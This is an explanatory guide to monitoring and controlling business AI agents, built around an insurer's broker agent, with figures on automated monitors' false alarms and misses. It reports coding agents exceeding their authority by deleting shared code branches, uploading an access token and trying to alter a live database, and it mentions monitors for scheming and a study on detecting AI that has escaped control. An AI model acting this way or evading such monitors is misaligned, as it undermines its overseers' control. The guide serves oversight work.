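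When the insurer sets its alarm threshold, it has to choose between more false alarms and later warnings. *KAISEN* (2026), a benchmark for auditing models that predict patients' risks, measured this trade-off with artificial drift. Doubling the threshold cut false alarms more than fivefold, but the number of patients a degraded model scored before any alarm rose from about 1,800 to 3,400. The insurer should accept many false alarms for its pricing model. Each one takes up perhaps a day of an actuary's time, while a missed change can cost $80 on every policy.

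### Steady inputs and late outcomes

The stability index would not have detected the insurer's worst problem. When repair costs rose, the mix of customers stayed the same, with 50% aged 50 or over, 30% in the middle group and 20% under 30. The index was therefore zero, even though the model was wrong by $80 per policy. The relationship between customers' details and the cost of their claims had changed, which can't be detected by comparing inputs alone. du Pisanie and colleagues describe a similar case in debt collection, where the mix of borrowers can look stable while inflation reduces their ability to repay.

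The index can also rise when nothing important has happened. Some lenders treat recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. If a new lender enters the market and checks everybody's credit record, all borrowers gain an extra enquiry and look riskier, though their finances haven't changed. The insurer should therefore investigate when the index triggers an alarm, rather than retrain the model automatically.

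A company can tell whether a model is accurate only by comparing its predictions with the outcomes, which come late. A lender that expects five of 100 new customers to default within a year has to wait a year to find out whether it was right. By then it may have replaced the model, so the result applies to a version it no longer uses. If the lender rejects an applicant, it can't learn whether she would have repaid.

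Partial outcomes can be worse than none if an analyst treats them as final. Suppose the true yearly cost of the insurer's January policies is $480 each, but only 60% of this has reached the accounts by the following January. The accounts show $288, so the model's estimate of $400 looks far too high, and an analyst might recommend a price cut. The analyst can correct for this by comparing policies of the same age. If earlier years' policies had also reached 60% of their final cost at this point, the analyst divides $288 by 0.6 and gets $480. This works only while claims settle at the usual speed. A backlog in the claims department would make the estimated final cost too low and the model look better than it is.

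The insurer can also track the average repair bill. Garages send their invoices within weeks, so a 20% rise would be visible months before the full cost of claims. The average bill doesn't measure the model's accuracy, but the rise would have given the actuaries a good reason to check it.

### Checking a random sample of runs

For bots and agents, a person can usually judge the result straight away, but nobody has time to judge every run. Checking a random sample can put a limit on the failure rate. If the claims bot got 1% of its entries wrong, the chance of finding no errors in 300 randomly chosen entries would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if a clerk checks 300 and finds no errors, the insurer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. When a sample contains no errors, the limit is approximately three divided by the number of runs checked, so 100 clean runs put it at about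 3%. A single error among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

A clerk who spends three minutes on each entry needs 15 hours to check 300. The bot enters about 4,000 claims a month, so an error rate just below 1% would still mean almost 40 claims with errors. Whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences, since a misspelt street name matters much less than a payment to the wrong person.

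The calculation depends on three conditions that are easy to break. The clerk has to use random numbers to choose entries from the full list, because the first 300 of the month all come from the same few days. The bot has to stay the same throughout, so a new version needs a new sample. The clerk also has to notice the errors. If she catches only 80% of them, the limit for 300 apparently clean entries is about 1.25%.

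A random sample can also contain too few of the cases that matter most. If 5% of the broker agent's requests concern adding a young driver, a random sample of 300 will contain about 15 of them. If the agent handles all 15 correctly, the insurer can conclude only that the failure rate for such requests is probably below 18%. The insurer should draw a separate, larger sample of any requests where a mistake would be expensive.

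### When a language model does the grading

Checking an agent's written replies takes longer than checking a bot's entries, so companies are tempted to have a second language model grade the replies. It can grade 1,000 overnight. Participants in NIST's workshops asked how automated grading should be combined with human checks, and Rao and colleagues list how to balance the two as an open question.

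The main problem is that the grader also makes mistakes, and when failures are rare, its false alarms can outnumber the real failures. Suppose 20 of 1,000 replies are wrong. If the grader rejects 80% of the wrong replies (16) and 5% of the 980 good ones (49), it rejects 65 in total. The measured failure rate is then 6.5%, when the true rate is 2%, and about three-quarters of the rejected replies are good.

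If the insurer knows how often the grader errs, it can correct the total with a formula that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

True rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

Here the corrected failure rate is (6.5% − 5%) ÷ (80% − 5%), or 2%. This result is sensitive to small errors in the grader's estimated error rates. If the insurer put the false alarm rate at 6% instead of 5%, it would calculate a failure rate of about 0.7%. To estimate the grader's error rates, people have to judge many of the same replies without seeing its verdicts, including enough wrong replies to measure the catch rate. They have to repeat this when the supplier changes the grading model, or a change in the grader may look like an improvement in the agent.

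The formula also can't correct for mistakes that the agent and the grader share. If both rely on the same language model and both misread a rule about drivers under 21, the grader will approve every reply that gets the rule wrong, and grading more replies won't help. A grader that is given only the conversation also can't tell whether a quoted price is correct, since $520 looks as plausible as $560. The insurer can check the price with a few lines of code that compare it with the pricing model's output. It can then use the language model for questions that code can't answer, such as whether the reply addressed the broker's question.

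## Logging and checking what agents do

A random sample shows the insurer how often the broker agent gets things wrong. To explain a particular mistake, the insurer also needs a record of every run, and to stop the next one, it needs checks that work while the agent is running.

### One run of the broker agent

On a Tuesday afternoon, a broker asks an agent what it would cost to add a client's son to the client's insurance policy from Monday. The agent replies that it would cost $310 a year. The next morning the broker calls to complain. The client has two policies, one for the family car and one for a van, and the agent quoted for the van instead of the car, which would have cost $190.

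The insurer has an ordinary system log of the run and also a trace.

| Time | Step | Ordinary system log | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | Request | A message arrived | The broker's words and account; the version of the agent's instructions |
| 14:02:11 | Model call | A connection to the model's supplier | The model's name, its full input, and its output: a request to find the client's policies |
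| 14:02:13 | Database query | The agent's account read two records | The search terms and both policies |
| 14:02:14 | Model call | Another connection | The output: a request to price the change on the van policy |
| 14:02:16 | Price request | One successful request | The details sent to the pricing model, and the result of $310 |
| 14:02:17 | Draft | Another connection | The full text of the reply |
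| 14:02:20 | Email sent | A message left the agent's address | The recipient and the text |

The system log shows no errors. It confirms that the agent read only this client's records, but it doesn't include the message, the choice between the two policies or the reply. From the trace, an operator can see that the database returned the right records and that the mistake happened in the second model call. She changes the instructions so that the agent asks which vehicle the broker means. If the search had returned only the van policy, she would have had to repair the search instead.

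Sentry's *AI Agent Observability* gives a similar example from software development. An ordinary monitoring tool reports a successful request that took 4.2 seconds. But the agent had made five model calls, and in the third it picked the wrong tool, received outdated information and summarised it accurately. Sentry sells tracing software, but the specialists whom Elsayed and Jones interviewed also often valued traces more than logs, and called them a "gold-mine" for finding faults. They also wanted a record of the agent's permissions at the time and how it had signed in. Some traces include the model's explanation of its steps, which isn't always a reliable account of how it reached its output.

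### A common format for traces

If every supplier names these steps differently, the insurer can't search all its agents' traces at once. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for recording what software does, is trying to solve this with conventions for generative AI. Each step is recorded as a "span", with a name, start and end times, and a place under a larger step. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows an `invoke_agent` span for the whole run, with a `chat` span under it for each model call and an `execute_tool` span for each tool use. The broker agent's run would have one `invoke_agent` span, three `chat` spans and three `execute_tool` spans (for the search, the price and the email).

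OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires only the type of operation and the model's provider in every case. It also requires an agent's name and version when they are available. Two other fields record the model the software requested and the model that produced the response. If a company requests a model by a general name and the supplier moves that name to a newer version, the second field can show when the change happened.

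By default, the spans contain no messages, tool inputs or results, because these often include personal data. A default trace of the Tuesday run would show seven spans with their durations and the amount of text processed, but not the two policies or the reply. The operator would learn little more from it than from the system log. Switching on full recording would create a second copy of the insurer's client details in a place that software engineers can read. Rao and colleagues report that participants in the NIST workshops asked how to review system logs while protecting privacy, and nobody had a general answer. The insurer could record full content only for agents with a full inventory entry, delete it after 90 days and let only the agent's four operators read it.

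The conventions are in use but unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June and that they still had the status "Development" and no official release on 21 August. In October, Fngi (2026) gave the same status in *Day 29｜展望：OpenTelemetry GenAI 語意慣例的下一步與生態系演進*, a post in a Chinese-language series on monitoring agents. Fngi also warned that a dashboard can silently lose data when a software update renames a field. Version 1.37 created this risk when it replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, a change listed in a table by the database company Greptime (2026). A chart that filters on the old name would show fewer runs after the update, and a manager might conclude that brokers were using the agent less. The insurer can guard against this by comparing the number of traced emails with the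 mail server's own count.

Someone also has to add the conventions to each framework, the ready-made code that developers build agents on. This takes substantial engineering time, according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026). OpenTelemetry is testing whether a team of agents can do much of that work, with engineers reviewing the plan and the code.

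A quicker option is to route all model traffic through one gateway that records it. Wang's employer, TrueFoundry, sells such a gateway, but he writes that a gateway alone can't produce a complete trace because it misses steps that don't pass through it. On that Tuesday, a gateway that handled only model traffic would have recorded the three model calls but not the database query.

### Four kinds of check

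Even a complete trace doesn't prevent anything. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a proposed framework for evaluating company agents, points out that logs can prove what happened without proving that a limit held. To stop a bad action, the insurer needs a check that runs before the action takes effect.

**Fixed rules.** The model only outputs a request to use a tool, so the agent's software can check that request before running it. The insurer might allow replies only to the broker who asked, require the quoted price to match the pricing model's output, and reject any policy change without an employee's approval number. These checks take almost no time. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), a rule-based monitor took a median of 7 microseconds per trace, compared with 3.6 seconds for the language model's work. Most of the effort is the staff time needed to write the rules and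 keep them up to date.

Rules miss whatever their writers didn't foresee. The van quote would have passed all three of the insurer's rules, because the reply went to the right broker, the price matched the pricing model and the agent changed nothing. Rules can also be badly chosen. The same monitor withheld answers that looked doubtful. Overall, 56% of answers were wrong, compared with 85% of those that one of its layers withheld. Another layer searched for certain numbers and mistook list numbering and parts of dates for them. Only 24% of the answers it withheld were wrong, so withholding answers at random would have worked better. On three open-weight models (models that anyone can download), the monitor as a whole was no more accurate than chance.

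*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) reports much better results for rules about matters such as customer consent. In each case study, the researchers ran 400 dialogues designed to provoke a violation and 50 ordinary ones. The rules blocked every violation and raised no false alarms. But the perfect catch rate follows from the test's design, which assumes that the software extracts the relevant facts from each dialogue without error. With only 50 ordinary dialogues in each case study, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%.

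**Statistical alerts** compare an agent's activity with its usual level. Suppose the broker agent reads an average of 36 policies an hour and the insurer sets an alert at 60. If requests arrived independently at a steady rate, chance would trigger the alert less than once a year. Real requests come in bursts, for example after a price rise, so false alarms would be more frequent. Counting events the software already records takes little computation, but the alert comes late. If a fault made the agent read one policy every second, it would have opened 60 clients' files by the time the alert went off.

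Statistical alerts can catch runaway loops, sudden bills and unusual access to data. They miss single mistakes, such as the van quote. They also miss faults present from the first day, because those are included in the normal level. IBM's *Advancing AI operations with AI Agent and LLM Observability* (2026) describes a product that automatically learns normal levels of performance, behaviour and cost, but gives no figures for how many real faults it finds or how many false alarms it raises.

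**A second language model** can read the trace and compare what the broker asked for with what the agent did. This check has a fair chance of catching the van quote, since the trace shows that there were two policies and that the agent never asked which one the broker meant. The check takes from under a second to several seconds. Brokers wait longer if it runs before each action, but if it runs afterwards, the email has already gone. In a test described below, a check cost between about a sixth of a cent and five cents per run.

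An AI monitor's mistakes are harder to predict than those of a rule. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes several choices designers have to make, such as how much of an agent's run to show the monitor and whether to give it a memory of earlier steps. It cites work by Arike and colleagues in which monitors often did better when given less information. The paper also used guard models, which are smaller models that label text as safe or unsafe according to a written policy. Guard models are often tied to a fixed list of dangers, so one that lists violent or illegal topics would have no label for an agent's quote on the wrong vehicle.

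**Human approval.** The agent prepares an action and a person decides whether it goes ahead. In one of Sure's examples, a finance agent may prepare a $75,000 payment, but the software doesn't send it until the required people have approved it. This is the slowest and most expensive check. If the broker agent submits 40 policy changes a day and each takes three minutes to review, the insurer spends two hours a day on them, and a change that arrives at 9 p.m. waits until morning. Reviewers miss errors that aren't visible on the approval screen, and people who approve the same kind of request all day tend to stop reading closely.

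The insurer can combine these checks so that each handles what the cheaper ones can't. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes how the payroll company Gusto sends its agents' tool requests through a proxy with fixed guards before a second model judges them. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, uses the same Anthropic checker, whose standard settings focus on destructive or out-of-bounds actions. According to a post by the software vendor Hyrax, Garner's Evan Magnussen also set it to block messages to other people, because the standard settings don't cover them. The insurer would face the same gap, since the broker agent mainly sends email.

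### How accurate are automated monitors?

The most detailed published figures are about agents that write code. Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its coding agent took more initiative than the user intended. In past cases, the agent deleted branches of shared code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to alter the structure of a live database. Anthropic then built "auto mode", in which a model checks whether an action may go ahead without the user's approval. The blog gu-log (2026) reports Anthropic's test results for the first filter alone and for the full system, in which a second stage rechecks what the first flags.

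| Test set | Error | First filter | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went too far | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms, but the miss rate on real cases rose to more than one in six. That rate is uncertain because only 52 real cases were tested and about nine were missed, which gives a standard confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The real cases are still the better guide for a company, since the system missed them three times as often as the artificial ones.

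Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers, along with attack tests and an analysis of real sessions. Auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure. However, Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and it compared auto mode with an average user clicking through prompts, which is a low standard for an insurer that employs trained reviewers.

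OpenAI has used a monitor to check its staff's coding agents. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that in five months the monitor covered tens of millions of runs and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, roughly seven a day. Many came from OpenAI's deliberate tests. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which is for rare and serious cases such as an agent coherently scheming against its instructions. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, along with others they hadn't reported. That is encouraging, but employees report only what they notice, so the comparison can't show how many bad runs both the staff and the monitor missed. The monitor reviewed runs after the fact, but OpenAI hopes that a faster version could check actions before they happen.

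*AutoRAS* (2026) compared monitors with human judgement. The researchers checked 100 runs of agents answering maths and general-knowledge questions for nine types of failure, making 900 yes-or-no judgements. Four language models gave the same answer as the humans in 94.9% to 96.6% of cases, at a cost of $0.17 to $4.89. The cheapest model was among the three most accurate.

These percentages may make the monitoring look better than it is. If half of the runs had one failure each and the rest had none, a monitor that always answered "no failure" would be right in 850 of the 900 judgements, or 94.4%, without catching any failures. A company should ask for the catch rate and the false alarm rate separately, because overall accuracy can hide a poor catch rate when failures are rare.

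None of these studies covers work like the broker agent's. The insurer can run its own test of a monitor by adding known mistakes, such as a quote for the wrong vehicle, to some old traces and counting how many the monitor flags.

### How many alerts people can review

Even an accurate monitor can produce more alerts than a company can handle. Suppose the insurer's agents eventually complete 100,000 runs a day, about 100 times as many as now, and 100 of those runs are bad. A monitor catches 90% of the bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

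- Real alerts: 90% of 100 = 90
- False alerts: 1% of 99,900 = 999
- Share of alerts that are real: 90 ÷ 1,089 = about 8%
- Review time at five minutes each: 5,445 minutes, or about 91 hours a day

The insurer would need 11 to 12 people doing only reviews for eight hours a day, or about 16 to cover the week if the agents also worked at weekends. At the earlier rate of $40 an hour, the reviews would cost about $3,600 a day. The monitor would add $170 to $4,900 if it cost as much per run as the models in *AutoRAS*, and ten bad runs a day would still go unnoticed.

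Reviewers' workload depends much more on the monitor's false alarm rate than on how many bad runs it catches. Catching 99 of the bad runs instead of 90 would add only nine alerts. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would reduce the total from 1,089 alerts to about 190, and nearly half of those would be real.

The insurer could also pass all 1,089 alerts to a second filter, such as a slower and more expensive model. Suppose it keeps 90% of the real alerts and dismisses 90% of the false ones. That leaves 81 real and about 100 false alerts, which two people can review in a day. But the number of bad runs that nobody sees rises from 10 to 19, the same trade-off as in Anthropic's figures. The calculation also assumes that the second filter doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. If both tend to flag the same kind of harmless run, the second will dismiss far fewer false alerts.

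Another option is to spend the reviewers' time where a mistake would do the most damage. Suppose 10,000 of the runs can change a record or move money, and 60 of the 100 bad runs are among them. Reviewers read all 153 alerts from those 10,000 runs and a random tenth of the 936 alerts from the other 90,000.

| Method | Alerts reviewed each day | Bad runs found | Share that are real | Hours | Full-time staff |
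|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 1,089 | 90 | 8% | 91 | 11 to 12 |
| One monitor and a second filter | 181 | 81 | 45% | 15 | 2 |
| One monitor with risk-based sampling | 247 | 58 | 23% | 21 | 2 to 3 |

Risk-based sampling finds the fewest bad runs, but it covers all 54 flagged runs that could have changed a record or moved money. If reviewers find four bad runs in a random tenth of the low-risk alerts, the insurer can estimate that about 40 of those alerts are real, and it can review more of them if the estimate grows. The insurer could also apply the second filter to the low-risk alerts and find more bad runs in the same staff time.

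Claude Code chooses what to check in a similar way. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes three tiers of action: reading files and other steps the user has allowed, editing files inside the project, and running system commands or contacting outside services. Only actions in the third tier go to the reviewing model.

A company doing this arithmetic with a supplier's figures has to check what the supplier counted. Anthropic's 0.4% is a rate per tool call, so a run with ten checked calls would have about a 4% chance of at least one false alarm. At 100,000 runs a day, about 4,000 would be interrupted.

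### Stopping an agent and repairing the damage

Suppose somebody removes the approval rule by mistake, and a reviewer finds at 3 p.m. that the broker agent has been changing policies without approval since the morning. One workshop participant told Rao and colleagues that the plan was unclear once a monitor had found an anomaly. Another asked whether there was a way to backtrack after harm. The insurer should settle both points before an incident like this happens.

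1. **Cut off access.** An administrator disables the agent's login and cancels its current token. If she only disables the login, the token may work for up to another hour, and an agent that makes one change every ten seconds could make 360 more.
2. **Pause what depends on it.** The dependency graph shows a second agent that writes to clients whenever their cover changes. It works correctly, but it is now sending letters about changes that nobody ordered. The administrator pauses it and holds the letters that are still waiting.
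3. **Save the evidence.** She copies the traces and the agent's settings before anyone edits them or a routine deletion removes them.
4. **List the changes.** The traces show 37 policy changes, each with the old and new values.
5. **Reverse them.** Thirty policies are unchanged since then, so she can restore the old values. An employee has edited five others in the meantime, and restoring an old copy would erase that work, so somebody has to correct them by hand. Clients have already made claims on the last two, and the claims department has to decide whether to honour the cover.
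6. **Restart.** The owner restores the approval rule, tests it and brings the agents back one at a time.

Stopping an agent between two linked actions can itself cause damage. If the agent has charged a client but not yet started her cover, she has paid for nothing. The policy software can prevent this by treating the charge and the cover as one transaction, so that either both take effect or neither does.

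Companies can sometimes restrict an agent instead of stopping it completely. Claude Code returns to asking the user for approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. The broker agent could similarly keep answering questions about prices while an employee handles every policy change.

Some actions can't be undone. The insurer can send a correction after the van quote, but the client may already have turned down another insurer's offer because of the first email. Once a stranger has read a client's claims history, deleting the email doesn't restore the client's privacy. A payment may be gone if the recipient has spent it, and a deleted record is lost if nobody kept a copy. Practitioners told Elsayed and Jones that irreversible harm was what they feared most when agents with permission to write to company systems fail. Sometimes a company can limit the harm without undoing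 the action. For example, Anthropic's engineers couldn't undo the upload of an access token, but a company in that position can cancel the token.

The insurer can set up its agents' tools so that more of their actions are reversible. The delete tool can mark a record as cancelled and keep it for 30 days. Payments can wait for a 5 p.m. batch, which leaves time to withdraw one. The mail tool can hold each reply for a minute, which is long enough for a second model to read it, though a person would need more time. Brokers would hardly notice a one-minute delay but would notice an hour, so the insurer should reserve longer holds for messages that contain a client's personal data or commit the insurer to a price.

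## What a company cannot see

The insurer could find the cause of the van quote because it runs the broker agent on a platform where it could record every step. It has no such record for the summary button. If a summary leaves out an open complaint, the insurer can't tell what text the language model received, which model wrote the summary, or whether last week's model would have made the same mistake. More monitoring software would help only a little, because the vendor and its suppliers hold the missing facts.

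### Features that vendors switch on

David Baum told TechTarget that many of the agents in software that companies buy are on by default and that most go undetected. Baum sells software for finding these agents, but recent changes at two large vendors support his first claim.

According to its documentation, Microsoft enabled Anthropic's language models by default in its Copilot assistant for most commercial customers in January 2026. It left them off in the European Union, Britain and the four countries of the European Free Trade Association, because the models process data outside the area that Microsoft calls its EU Data Boundary. Microsoft then added a separate setting for Copilot in Excel and PowerPoint, with Word to follow. According to its notice to administrators, reproduced in itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default*, this setting took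 effect in the same European countries on 4 May and was on by default. Processing would again take place outside the boundary, though Microsoft would store no customer data there. An administrator who had left the January setting off had to find and change the second one to keep the models off in these apps.

She had about a month to do it, since Cloudscout's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default* (2026) dates the notice to 3 April. GitHub's *Default model enablement for Copilot Business and Enterprise* (2026) gave business customers of its coding assistant 28 days before new models began to appear by default. Administrators can opt out, and GitHub keeps any choice they have already made about a particular model. The default also excludes open-weight models and those outside GitHub's data retention agreement. But the 28 days applied only to the introduction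 of the policy, so a company that keeps the default may first hear of a later model when its developers are already using it.

### Model changes that nobody announces

A vendor may also change the model behind a feature without telling customers. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues looked for such changes from the outside. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the single letter "x" to 189 model services from ten providers. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one), and these services return the highest few. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers compared each day's averages with the previous day's and flagged only very large shifts.

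The researchers found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers, or about 0.86 per service per year. None were in OpenAI's 19 services. Of the 37, 34 affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same because anyone can download a fixed copy. The researchers asked providers about some earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply, and two said they couldn't share details, though one of those added that it makes changes regularly.

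No provider confirmed a change, so the count depends on the statistics alone. The test can't tell a new model from new hardware, and some of the changes may not have mattered to customers. In one case the probabilities stayed the same but the tokens attached to them changed, probably because of a superficial change in how the service splits up text.

Sometimes the supplier doesn't know about a change either. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure faults at Anthropic that made its Claude models' answers worse in 2025. At their peak the faults affected 16% of requests to one model, yet they went undetected for weeks. A contract requiring notice of changes would not have helped customers during those weeks, because Anthropic didn't know about the faults.

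### Suppliers behind the supplier

*Data Risks* (Berry, 2026) points out that the data Microsoft sends to Anthropic goes to data centres that mostly belong to Amazon and Google. An employee's question about a spreadsheet can therefore involve three companies, and her employer may have a Copilot contract only with Microsoft.

With agents, the chain of companies involved can differ from one run to the next. Suppose an insurer buys an agent that checks repair bills. The agent sends photographs of the damage to an image-recognition company and the list of parts to a price service, which has an agent of its own. The insurer submits a bill and gets back a single figure. If that figure is $300 too low, the insurer can't tell which company made the mistake, and the agent's vendor may not be able to either. Trading firms have had similar trouble with algorithms they buy.

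Rao and colleagues found the same problem in their workshops and reading for NIST. They cite research in which developers, hosts and providers each have only partial information about a deployed system. A developer doesn't know how people use its model unless the companies that deploy it track this and report back. Those companies often can't see the model's components or the data behind it. One workshop participant said "we just don't have visibility" into what third-party applications will do with a customer's data. The workshop remarks are anonymous, so they show what specialists find difficult but not how many companies have each problem.

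*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 14 specialists about detecting AI systems that have escaped human control. It concludes that much of the most useful evidence, such as suppliers' internal logs, is proprietary, and that outsiders can see less of an agent when it runs on local machines instead of in the cloud. The insurer, however, would see more of its repair-bill agent if it ran the agent on its own servers, because it would then hold many of the logs that the vendor now keeps.

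Agents that belong to someone else are also hard to identify. The broker agent has its own login, but that login identifies it only within the insurer. When a question arrives from a broker's office, the insurer can't tell whether the broker or her own AI agent wrote it. Rao and colleagues describe agent identifiers as neither standardised nor mature. One proposal is to hide a mark in the text an agent generates, but a hostile user can easily remove it.

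### Private accounts and scattered logs

The insurer may find out that staff use private chatbots and still have no record of what they typed. Rao and colleagues note that people may turn to private accounts for certain questions even when they have an approved tool. The chatbot's supplier has a contract with the employee, not the insurer, so it has no obvious reason to hand over a conversation. The employee may also have deleted it.

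Records of approved systems can disappear too, because each company in the chain deletes them on its own schedule. Suppose the client with the car and the van had complained seven months after the quote instead of the next morning. Under these invented retention periods, the insurer would have only part of the evidence.

| Record | Where it is | Kept for | Available after seven months? |
|---|---|---|---|
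| Which policies the agent read | Insurer's policy software | Seven years | Yes |
| Full trace | Agent platform | 90 days | No |
| Text sent to and from the model | Model's supplier | 30 days | No |
| The emailed quote | Insurer's mail server | Two years | Yes |
| How the question was drafted | Broker's office | Unknown | Perhaps |

The insurer could show that the agent read both policies and quoted $310, but it could no longer prove which policy the agent had priced unless someone reran the calculation.

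Even when all the records exist, they are difficult to match because each supplier numbers its requests differently and the clocks may disagree by a few seconds. Rao and colleagues list fragmented logging as a barrier, and cite a paper that argues that communication delays make it impossible to record the state of many agents at one instant. The insurer can attach the same reference number to every request in a run, but this works only as far along the chain as suppliers agree to store the number.

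### Why an agent chose one policy over another

A complete trace shows that the broker agent priced the van policy, but not what led the model to choose it, even if the model wrote out some reasoning first. The model may have written "The van policy allows extra drivers, so the change belongs there" but picked that policy only because it came first in the search results.

Rao and colleagues cite research by Baker and others in which monitoring a model's written reasoning showed early promise. Baker and others also warned that developers might have to accept slightly weaker models or higher running costs to keep that reasoning useful for monitoring. The problem may be growing, since OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor in this way than its predecessor.

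An experiment is better evidence than the model's own explanation. The insurer can repeat the request 20 times with the van listed first and 20 times with the car listed first. It needs the repeats because an agent may handle the same request differently each time. If the agent picks the van in 17 of the 20 runs that list the van first and in 3 of the 20 that list the car first, the order of the list almost certainly affects its choice, whatever reasoning appears in the trace. The insurer should use invented policies, because a test on real ones could send a client 40 emails.

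### Privacy limits on monitoring

The insurer could record more, but a fuller trace would also reveal more about its staff, even though nobody intended to monitor them. The agent that summarises claim files runs under each user's login, so its trace shows which claims handler opened which file, at what minute, and what they typed. A manager could use it to work out how many files each handler finishes in an hour, and might also learn that one of them had asked the agent for help with a resignation letter.

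In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to such traces, and Britain has kept a similar law. An employer needs a specific purpose and a legal basis for recording personal data, may collect only what that purpose requires, and must delete the data when it is no longer needed. It must also tell staff what it records and, if the monitoring is likely to pose a high risk to them, assess the effects before it starts. Clients and staff can ask for a copy of the data held on them, which may include parts of a trace. The GDPR sets no fixed period for keeping logs, so the insurer would have to justify keeping its logs for 90 days.

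Germany's Works Constitution Act gives works councils a say over monitoring systems, even if the employer doesn't plan to monitor anyone. So a company with a works council would usually need its agreement before recording full traces of an agent that staff use. In the United States the rules vary by state. New York, for example, requires private employers that monitor email or internet use to tell new staff in writing.

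In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a company had read an engineer's messages, some to his fiancée, and dismissed him for personal use of its systems. The European Court of Human Rights found that Romania's courts had failed to protect his privacy, partly because they had not established whether the company had warned him in advance about the nature and extent of the monitoring.

Privacy also limits what suppliers can share. Rao and colleagues cite a paper noting that activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally pass on without consent, and that promises to other business customers may also prevent sharing. Removing names doesn't fully solve this, because even if an agent's identifier reveals nothing about its user, the times and details of the agent's actions can still identify her.

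The insurer can reduce the conflict by keeping two records. It deletes the full text after 90 days, as before, but for two years it keeps a short record of the time, the agent's version, the tools it used, the policy number and the price. Seven months after the van quote, the short record would show that the agent had priced the wrong policy. It would not contain the broker's words, so the insurer might never learn whether she had mentioned the car. The short record is still personal data, and team managers should not be able to search it by employee.

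### Contract terms on notice, logs and audits

The insurer could ask the summary button's vendor for 30 days' notice of any new model, with the old one available in the meantime for comparison. The insurer would still have to test the new model, but it would know when to do so. The GDPR already requires similar notice of new companies. A supplier that handles personal data for a customer needs the customer's authorisation to bring in another company. If that authorisation is general, the supplier has to announce each addition or replacement so that the customer can object. Microsoft's use of Anthropic falls under this rule, but a switch from one Anthropic model to the next does not.

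With the vendor's logs, the insurer could see which model wrote a particular summary and from what text. As Baum warned, some vendors charge extra for such records, so the insurer should ask about them before it signs.

An audit right lets the customer, or an auditor it appoints, inspect the supplier. The GDPR requires suppliers to allow audits of how they handle a customer's personal data. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has also required banks, insurers and other financial companies to include rights of access, inspection and audit in their contracts for technology that supports critical or important functions. The claims software might count as such technology, but the summary button alone probably would not. Large suppliers often offer an outside auditor's report instead of a visit. That report can confirm that the supplier controls who sees customer data,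 but it is unlikely to cover whether summaries mention open complaints.

It is unclear how often vendors agree to more than the law requires. GitHub and Microsoft gave about a month's notice, but they chose that period themselves and offered it to everyone. None of the four providers named in the 2025 study by Chauvin and colleagues would describe a suspected change afterwards. An insurer with 5,000 staff is unlikely to get Microsoft to rewrite its contract, but it has a better chance with a small vendor that depends on the insurer's business.

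### Bills of materials for AI

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a program's components. An AI bill of materials adds the models, their training data, their licences and their known limitations. For the summary button, the insurer could use it to find out which language model the vendor uses and who made it. It would not show how good the summaries are, and it would be out of date if the vendor changed the model without issuing a new bill.

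In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the G7 countries published minimum elements for lists of the components in AI systems, grouped into seven clusters, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*. The guidance is voluntary, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026). The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026), which covers all software, including AI, advises buyers to request such lists.

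A list can only contain what somebody has documented. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used an automatic tool to generate lists for 97,940 models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. The lists scored an average of 54 out of 100 for completeness. Every list got 20 of its points for required fields, such as its own serial number. About 73% of the lists gave a licence and 39% named any datasets. The section on topics like limitations and ethical considerations was about 20% complete on average.

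Some of these gaps may come from the tool. Three of the five fields in one category were empty in almost every list, which suggests that the tool rarely finds that information even where it exists. The study also covers public models and lists the researchers generated themselves, so it doesn't show how often commercial vendors supply lists or how complete those lists are.

### Testing a supplier's system from outside

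The insurer needs less help from a vendor if it tests the system itself. The "x" test would cost about 14 cents a year for each service at one model's prices, compared with $146 or more for two older methods. But the test requires token probabilities, which were returned by only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers.

The newer method from Chauvin and colleagues needs only the model's answers. It uses prompts for which the two most likely next tokens have almost the same probability.

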